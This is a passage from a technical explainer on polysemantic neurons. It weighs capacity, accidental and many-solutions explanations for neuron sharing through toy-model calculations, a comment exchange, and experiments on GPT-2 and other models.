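| Features become rarer, m above n | No sharing at any p. **Tested, fails with compressed inputs** | No change. **Not tested** | Single-feature solutions become available, but training may miss them. **Tested with compressed inputs** |
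| m rises towards n | Sharing falls and ends at m = n. **Partly tested** | No prediction | Depends on the training setup. **Partly tested** |
| m rises beyond n | No sharing. **Tested, fails** | Shared neurons fall as 1/m. **Tested for n = 256** | Sharing can persist at any width. **Tested at a few widths** |
| n rises, m fixed | No sharing until n = m, then more. **Partly tested** | Shared neurons rise as n² while n is below m. **Not tested** | More overlapping arrangements exist, but training may avoid them. **Not tested** |

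The capacity view has the best support where neurons are scarce, mainly from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 activity sweeps. Its prediction about m approaching n is only partly tested, because most experiments measured shared dimensions in linear hidden layers, and Jermyn and colleagues' width sweep used compressed inputs. Above m = n, its failures count against a shortage of neurons as the only cause, but a shortage of input dimensions can still explain the dense end of Jermyn and colleagues' activity sweep.

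The many-solutions view seldom predicts whether sharing should rise or fall, so it is hard to refute. The accident view makes the most exact predictions, but only the dependence on m has been tested, with n fixed at 256 and one feature active at a time. A useful next experiment would count the features that share a neuron in networks like Jermyn and colleagues', at several widths above n and for more than one value of n. On logarithmic axes, accidental sharing should fall along a straight line as the layer widens, while sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should be absent at these widths.

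## Whether accidental sharing survives joint activity and a hidden ReLU

The formula n²/(4m) for accidentally shared neurons comes from a model in which no training input contains two features and hidden values can be negative. Both properties are unusual, and both help features share a neuron without increasing the loss. Readers raised both points in the comments on *Incidental polysemanticity*, which first appeared as a forum post in November 2023.

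### The exchange about joint activity

One commenter guessed that the result depended heavily on the training data, because features i and j never occur on the same input. The commenter wanted an experiment where each feature is active independently, with a probability that is not too small, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They predicted that sharing would then fall very significantly, and probably to zero if the probabilities were high enough and training lasted long enough.

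Lecomte agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features would very rarely occur together. Lecomte expected competition between neurons to usually decide the outcome, and said it would be worth measuring. The commenter found this plausible but still wished the model had an adjustable rate of co-occurrence.

The commenter also asked why the model needed an L1 penalty at all. They argued that sharing doesn't increase the loss with or without the penalty, so removing it should leave "a complicated mess" in which every neuron is highly polysemantic. Lecomte replied that every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but the hidden layer could then rotate freely, so individual neurons would mean little. The angles between the feature directions would matter instead. With one feature active at a time, any angles of at least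 90 degrees are equally good, and Lecomte wasn't sure that such a solution should count as polysemantic. The commenter accepted this reply.

### What a collision costs

Neither paper calculates how much joint activity changes the loss, but two features are enough to work it out. Suppose the two feature directions have length 1 and inner product g. When both features are active at strength 1, the raw output for each is 1 + g instead of 1, so the squared errors add up to 2g² whatever the sign of g. When only one feature is active, the false output for the other is ReLU(g), which is zero if g is negative.

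If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected error is 2pg² for a positive overlap and 2p²g² for a negative one. A negative overlap thus adds p times as much error as a positive overlap of the same size, whereas in the original data it added none.

The extreme case, g = −1, is a neuron shared by two features with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel completely when both are active at equal strength. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, the neuron carries only the difference, so the outputs are 0.6 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.4. When one feature is active, the other is also active a fraction p of the time, or 1% at p = 0.01 and half at p = 0.5.

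Giving each feature its own neuron removes all of this error, which is 2 on a joint input, but adds 2λ to the penalty because the shared neuron was inactive there. For any λ below 1, shared and separate neurons are therefore no longer tied, and separate neurons are better. Joint activity also narrows the choice of angles Lecomte described, since 90 degrees is now better than any wider angle.

### Why a finished collision is stable

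A lower loss elsewhere doesn't help if gradient descent can't get there. Suppose training has already put both features on neuron 1 and left neuron 2 idle. Now rotate feature 2 slightly towards the idle neuron, so that its direction is (−√(1−δ²), δ). The error on a joint input falls from 2 to 2(1 − δ²), a saving of 2δ². The L1 penalty rises by about λδ whenever feature 2 is active. For small δ, the expected loss changes by about

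λpδ − 2p²δ².

The first term is larger when δ is small enough. With λ = 0.01, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.00001 and the error falls by only 0.000002, so gradient descent moves feature 2 back. The collision is a local minimum, though not the best solution.

To escape, the feature has to get past a hump in the loss that peaks at about δ = λ/(4p) when λ/(4p) is small. The table gives the peak's position for λ = 0.01, including the terms the approximation leaves out.

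| Activity p | δ at the top of the hump | Rotation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.3° |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.4° |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 12° |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 37° |

These numbers assume that both lengths are fixed at 1. If the lengths can change, one feature grows slightly longer than the other, because it then produces a small output when both features are active. The hump remains, but its peak shifts, especially for frequent features. Only feature 2 uses neuron 2, so changing the sign of δ leaves every output the same. The reconstruction error can therefore depend only on δ², while the penalty depends on |δ|.

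The same argument applies to each training example separately. At δ = 0, no example's reconstruction error has a slope in δ, so the random choice of examples can't move feature 2 off its neuron. Longer training alone shouldn't break up a finished collision, which counts against part of the commenter's prediction. A small disturbance to the weights would break it up when features are common, but not when they are rare.

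### Which arrangement training reaches

The stability calculation does not predict how often collisions form. Training starts with every feature spread over all the neurons (with m = 256, a typical starting weight is about 0.06), and joint activity affects the weights throughout the time they are concentrating. A feature under pressure on one neuron may still have usable weights on others.

When two features share one neuron with weights of 0.6 and −0.4, the original model treats this as a benign collision, with no interference on either weight. With joint activity, both weights shrink as they would in a malign collision, but p times as strongly. At p = 0.01, the larger weight loses 0.16% of its size per unit of time and the smaller one 0.36%. Meanwhile, the L1 penalty widens the gaps between each feature's weights, which favors the neuron where that feature's weight is already strongest.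 When only a few weights are left, the gaps grow at a rate of roughly 2λ.

The outcome should therefore depend on p relative to λ. Lecomte and colleagues used λ = 0.00001 in their simulation of a single feature. At that value, the push from joint activity on features with p = 0.01 would be more than a hundred times as strong as the stretching, and most collisions should break up while free neurons remain. At λ = 0.01, the stretching would be stronger than the push, and many collisions should survive.

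This estimate is rough because it treats one pair at a time, ignores the rest of the layer, and assumes the features are independent. If they aren't, p should be the fraction of one feature's appearances in which the other is also present.

If the estimate is right, the commenter and Lecomte were describing two ends of the same range. For accidental sharing to survive, unrelated features must occur together rarely relative to the strength of whatever concentrates features on single neurons. When that is a weak penalty, it acts slowly enough for even rare joint inputs to affect the outcome. One could test this by training the original model at several values of p and λ and checking whether the number of shared neurons drops once p is well above λ.

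Joint activity should also make shared neurons easier to repair. In the original model, splitting a shared neuron into two noisy copies separates the features only about half the time, but with joint activity the loss favours separation. After the split, both features already have weights on both neurons, so neither has to grow a weight from zero, where the loss would rise at first. When p is well above λ, the two directions should move apart faster than the penalty can push both features onto the same copy.

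### A hidden ReLU removes the opposite signs

The other objection concerns the negative hidden values. Katta, another reader of the post, asked whether the features were aligned with the neurons closely enough for the result to count. Katta thought that a hidden nonlinearity or an L1 penalty makes single-feature neurons the default, and that superposition then pushes features to share neurons when they are sparse enough. On that view, a more principled demonstration would use a nonlinearity on the hidden layer and m greater than n.

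Lecomte answered that the L1 penalty had already aligned the features completely. This settles the question of alignment but leaves open what would happen if hidden values couldn't be negative, since the model's benign collisions depend on negative values. The original post listed nonlinear activation functions and layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's values) as other sources of competition worth studying.

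If the hidden layer has a ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and the readout keeps the same weights, a feature whose only weight is −1 produces a hidden value of zero when it is active alone, and the network outputs nothing for it. Two features that share a neuron can each activate it on their own only if both weights are positive. The table compares the possibilities, with weights of 0.707 in the same-sign case.

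| Arrangement | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Separate neurons | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Opposite signs, linear hidden layer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Opposite signs, hidden ReLU | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Same sign, hidden ReLU | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Same-sign sharing is never free on the original data. If the two positive weights are a and b, and each feature appears alone equally often, the errors for the two inputs add up to

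1 + (1 − a² − b²)².

The smallest possible total is 1, and every pair of weights with a² + b² = 1 reaches it. That includes a = 1 and b = 0, where the network ignores feature 2. The L1 penalty grows with a + b, so among these pairs it favors those where the neuron represents only one feature. With a spare neuron available, the total could be zero.

A hidden ReLU thus turns every benign collision of this kind into one that raises the loss. Features still compete for neurons. Each feature now concentrates on its largest positive weight, and two features still have a 1/m chance of having their largest positive weights on the same neuron. All of these contests are malign. For n = m = 256, there are about 128 of them at the start, compared with about 64 malign contests in the original model.

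A feature that loses the competition for a neuron can usually grow on another neuron where it still has a positive weight. If all its other positive weights have already vanished, the network may end up not representing it at all. An unlucky initialization would then lead to a missing feature rather than a shared neuron.

### When joint activity encourages sharing

Joint activity also has the opposite effect in the last row of the table. Same-sign sharing gives wrong outputs for single features but correct outputs when both are active, so the more often two features occur together, the less error their shared neuron causes. Sharing also has a lower L1 penalty on joint inputs, 1.41λ compared with 2λ for separate neurons.

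This helps explain a theoretical result that seems to contradict the commenter. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders from a high probability that two features are active together, whether or not they are positively correlated. The sharing arises because the autoencoder must reconstruct the input accurately under a limit on how much information the hidden code may use, and it can arise in narrow autoencoders as well as wide ones. Earlier experimental work found the same failures and attributed them to correlation.

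A ReLU autoencoder can't use opposite signs, so joint activity has no cancelling pairs to break up, but joint activity can favor merging two features into one neuron. In the small tied model with λ = 0.01, a neuron with two weights of 0.707 does better than separate neurons only if each feature appears without the other in less than about 0.6% of its appearances. Two such features hardly vary independently, so one could fairly call them a single feature. A stricter limit on the code would also favor merging features that occur together less consistently.

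### Harmless sharing without negative values

The sign argument covers features whose weights are all on one neuron. It doesn't rule out the other kind of harmless sharing that Lecomte and colleagues suggested, in which the context shows which feature is meant. In fact, the tied model with a hidden ReLU can do this exactly. Let features A and B share neuron 1, while neurons 2 and 3 represent two contexts. A occurs only in context 1 and B only in context 2. Use these weights:

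- A: (1, 0, −1)
- B: (1, −1, 0)
- Context 1: (0, 1, 0)
- Context 2: (0, 0, 1)

| Active | Hidden values | Outputs for A, B, context 1, context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| B in context 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Context 1 only | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Context 2 only | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

All the outputs are correct. The ReLU removes the negative weights' effect on the hidden values, but the readout uses the same weights, and there they cancel the unwanted output. When B is active in context 2, for example, the raw output for A is 1 − 1 = 0. The L1 penalty is the same as with four neurons and no sharing, so the loss is again equal in the two cases.

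This example has a hidden ReLU and often has two active features, so it partly answers both objections. It still works only if A and B never occur together or in each other's contexts. If A appears in context 2, the hidden values are (1, 0, 0) and the network outputs both A and B. The solution was also written by hand. In training, the network would have to learn the negative weights before interference pushed one of two features off a neuron they initially shared, and nobody seems to have shown that this happens.

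### Experiments since the exchange

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have counted shared neurons in a version of the original model with a variable rate of co-occurrence or a hidden ReLU. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) called for research on the tradeoff between performance and polysemanticity. Each piece of related evidence differs from the original model in some important way.

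The networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained in 2022 already had most of what the two readers asked for, namely joint activity, hidden ReLUs and spare neurons. Many neurons were still shared at low learning rates, but they received compressed inputs and responded to most of the features. This looks nothing like the sharing that occurs when a pair of features happens to start on the same neuron. The networks therefore show that some sharing can survive joint activity and a hidden ReLU, without showing that accidental sharing can.

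The theory of Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) covers a hidden ReLU directly. Each neuron's output weight starts at zero and becomes positive or negative very early in training, depending on the neuron's random starting direction, so the proof doesn't have to assign the signs in advance. The analysis of how each neuron then specialises leaves out interactions between neurons. They justify this by starting the network with weights so small that the neurons barely affect one another's errors.

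In the accident view, Lecomte and colleagues' features each settle on a neuron, so two features can end up sharing one. In this theory each neuron instead settles on a cluster, and two neurons that settle on the same cluster are duplicates. The risk is that some cluster is left without a neuron. If all 25 clusters were equally likely, covering every one would take about 95 neurons on average, compared with 625 under the n² rule.

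That makes accidental sharing look less inevitable in ReLU layers with small starting weights. However, each example contains only one cluster, so the theory doesn't cover joint activity. Most of the contributing neurons in the trained ReLU networks were also not specialised.

Informal experiments published on a personal website varied the starting weights in small networks with eight features and 12 neurons per hidden layer. Features in the same group were often active together. Starting with weight directions at right angles lowered the average interference score from 8.70 to 8.11 over ten random seeds, but the ordinary networks' scores had a standard deviation of 1.45, so the difference could easily be chance. Changing the weight penalty and the activation function together produced a larger drop, to 7.14, but the experiments can't separate the effects of the two changes. The score measures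 overlap between directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the hidden layer, not how many features each neuron carried. The experiments also kept the rate of joint activity fixed, so they didn't test the commenter's prediction.

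## Telling the causes apart in trained networks

Without a known list of features, it is hard to tell why a neuron in a trained language model responds to two seemingly unrelated things. The cause could be any of those covered so far, or the neuron might represent a single feature that the researcher hasn't recognised.

### Three layers with the same neuron

Suppose feature A raises neuron 1 and feature B lowers it by the same amount. At least three different two-neuron layers fit this observation.

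| Cause | Direction of A | Direction of B | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | none, so neuron 2 is idle |
| Crowding | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | C at (0, 1) and D at (0, −1) |
| Rotation | (0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, 0.707) | none |

Neuron 1 behaves identically in the first two layers, and only the size of its response differs in the third. We need to know whether C and D exist to tell accident from crowding, and we need to measure how both neurons respond to both features to recognise the rotation.

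A real layer has thousands of neurons and an unknown number of features, which can't be inferred from the richness of the training data. As Chan points out in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the world might contain 10 million features while a network of width 10,000 represents only ten of them. A reader of that post added that a direction that looks polysemantic may represent a single concept the researcher doesn't know. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a direction that tracks entropy respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and call it polysemantic.

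Descriptions of neurons are also less reliable than they look. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the inputs that produced the strongest activations and found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

### What counts as evidence of superposition

According to Shi and colleagues, a set of neuron labels does not show how many features a layer represents or whether the features' directions overlap. A decoder that recovers, to a stated accuracy, more features than the layer has dimensions would be stronger evidence.

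Such a count is hard to get. A linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of the neurons predicts a chosen property, can miss features that share a dimension because a linear readout separates them poorly. A sparse autoencoder can overcount by splitting one feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

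Even a reliable count wouldn't show why two particular features share a neuron, because chance can still decide the pairing in a crowded layer.

Chan expects superposition to explain a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons in real networks, but has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model and does not have a clear idea of how to do so. Chan also doubts that rotation explains the obvious cases, in which a neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

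### What each view predicts

Experiments that change or retrain the network can reveal more than a single neuron's responses can. The table gives the predictions for three such experiments.

| Test | Capacity view | Accident view | Many-solutions view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from other random starts | The less important features share each time, though their partners may change | Different pairs share, but about as many | The amount of sharing depends more on settings such as the learning rate than on the random start |
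| Split a shared neuron and keep training | The features separate and the loss falls | The features sometimes separate, with little change in the loss | The result depends on the training settings |
| Compare important and unimportant features | Important features have their own neurons | Importance makes little difference | No fixed prediction |

The last entry for the accident view is an extrapolation, because all the features in its toy model were equally important. A fourth test is to widen the layer. This should end neuron sharing if the capacity view is right, but reduce it only gradually if the accident view is right.

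### Retraining from other random starts

This test seems like an easy way to identify accidents. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the accident model produces about 64 shared neurons per network. Two features that share a neuron in one network have a 1 in 511 chance of sharing one in the next, so two networks would have on average about 0.13 such pairs in common.

But crowding can give almost the same result. If 256 equally important features must form opposite pairs on 128 neurons, and the pairing is random, two networks would have about 0.5 pairs in common on average. A change of partners between networks is therefore weak evidence of accident. Repeated pairs would be more informative, because random pairing should seldom produce them.

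*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports this kind of change in pairs of toy networks that had different random starts and had to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The features that both networks represented were arranged differently across their neurons, and almost no neuron had a correlation of 0.5 or more with its best match in the other network.

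The largest test of this kind on language models compares neurons rather than features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Versions of the same size differed only in their random starts. The researchers recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size.

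Some correlation would appear even if the axes meant nothing. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" therefore repeats the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, which is roughly a rotation, and subtracts the result. It calls a neuron universal if the average difference is above 0.5. In the medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

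Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart in another network trained on the same data. The search covered the whole network, so a feature with its own neuron would be matched even if it moved to a different position. The low numbers suggest that the mixtures change from run to run, or that features don't line up with neurons. Accident, crowding with arbitrary partners and rotation can all produce this result, so the test can't be used to distinguish them.

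Before the activation function, the non-universal neurons' activity usually had a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. Suppose each feature has a kurtosis of 300, as a normally distributed feature does if it is active 1% of the time. A neuron that carries two such features equally has a kurtosis of about 150, and it takes almost 300 features to bring this down to 4. Most GPT-2 neurons thus look more like broad mixtures than like the pairs in the accident model. However, GPT-2's neurons read from a layer with a quarter as many dimensions as there are neurons, and interference in that layer could lower the kurtosis enough to hide one or two very rare features in a neuron's activity.

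Some evidence also suggests that sharing isn't random. *Signal in the Noise*, a 2026 conference paper, found that some pairs of unrelated features interfere in both GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M, which were trained separately. If the interference were accidental, the same pair should rarely appear in both models. But the features came from sparse autoencoders, so this evidence depends on how well the autoencoders identified them.

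### Following the same neurons through training

If sharing is settled early in training, as in the accident model, a neuron's role should change little afterwards. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar correlation test to five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. The proportion of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.6% after 200,000 and 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

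This shows that most of the recurring neurons are in place a quarter of the way through training. It is much weaker evidence about whether features share neurons, because Nandan and colleagues didn't measure how many features each neuron carried. A stable neuron could carry one feature or a stable mixture of several. The first checkpoint also comes too late to show the competition between starting weights that the accident view describes.

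### Do important features get their own neurons?

The universal neurons offer indirect evidence on importance. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons usually had large weights, strongly negative input biases and rare, large activations. Many responded to something recognisable, such as a particular word, a letter or a medical context. The single-feature neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also typically had negative biases and activated rarely.

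Gurnee and colleagues took the universal neurons' large weights as a sign of importance, because training penalised large weights. Nandan and colleagues tested importance more directly by setting neurons to zero. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing the others, and the effect was largest in the first layer.

These results fit the capacity view better than the accident view, in which important features are about as likely to collide as unimportant ones. But the prediction is about important features, and both studies looked at important neurons, so an important feature spread over many neurons would not show up in either. Large weights are also an imperfect guide to importance, since most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the token that marks the start of a text.

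Near-duplicate neurons also complicate the capacity view. Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to respond to the same thing, including 105 for the start-of-text token. If neurons were scarce, we wouldn't expect several to represent one feature while other features have to share a neuron. One explanation they offered is that the duplicates respond to the same frequent feature, but each also responds to a different set of rarer ones. Very few had nearly identical weights, which supports this explanation but would also fit several neurons estimating the same feature independently. The first explanation has a precedent in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network, where many shared neurons had one primary feature and several weaker ones.

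### Widening and splitting

The effect of widening a language model is harder to interpret than the effect of widening a toy model, because a larger network may also learn more features. If the number of features n grows along with the number of neurons m, sharing can stay the same or increase even when a shortage of neurons is its only cause.

The existing comparisons across model sizes were not designed to test the effect of width. Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the proportion of universal neurons falls as models grow, but left the question open. The medium GPT-2 had a smaller proportion than the small one, but Pythia-160M, which is closer in size to the small GPT-2, had about the same proportion as the medium one. A better test would widen one layer, keep the rest of the network and the data fixed, and follow a set of features identified beforehand.

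Splitting a neuron avoids part of this problem because it starts from a trained network. *Incidental polysemanticity* only proposed the splitting procedure, which would need two controls to identify why features share a neuron. One would continue training without a split, and the other would split a neuron with a single known feature. Without these controls, a lower loss might come from the extra training or the extra neuron, regardless of why the features shared a neuron.

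In related experiments, Kong and colleagues divided each neuron's inputs between the new neurons instead of copying them. Shi and colleagues report that the method also improved convolutional networks, deeper networks and classifiers that used the outputs of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The capacity view predicts better accuracy, but a wider, more sparsely connected network might be more accurate for reasons unrelated to sharing.

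Elhage and colleagues suggested another test, based on how much computation neurons require. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every input, so an extra neuron for a rare feature adds computation even when the feature is absent. If only the active neurons had to be computed, separate neurons would require no more computation than a shared one, and they would remove the interference between features. They therefore predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

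The toy models' creators were themselves cautious about real networks. Elhage and colleagues treated their detailed catalogue of geometric shapes as tentative. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls itself a preliminary report. It treats its simplified model as representative, but leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is accidental and whether the final weights alone could reveal this.

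### One word with several senses

Some apparent sharing may have none of these causes. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers may be detecting the word rather than combining two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much this matters by comparing pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
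|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice: most overlap | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside: second |
| **Different words** | two synonyms: third | two unrelated words: least overlap |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. It compared the neurons' activity at those words in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. Activity was consistently more similar for one word used in two senses than for two words with the same sense. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared sense.

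The main measure, R, is the difference between those two conditions divided by the difference between the highest and lowest of the four. If the effects of word and meaning are additive, which was approximately true, the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. These shares may be somewhat too high, because synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing and the design attributes the effect of any difference in their meaning to the word.

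Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same flagged neuron, about 57% contained the same word. This figure covers only words with several senses, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. Correcting the scores for word detection removed the label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and from 10.4% on average across layers, so most kept it. They consider these percentages lower bounds, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

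The remaining neurons could be shared for any of the reasons above, but the word detectors can make the test results misleading. The most common type of universal neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' study responded to a single word or part of a word. A researcher who counted the two senses of "bank" as separate features could find both on the same neuron in every retrained model, and might conclude that the sharing was systematic when the neuron represented only one feature, the word itself.
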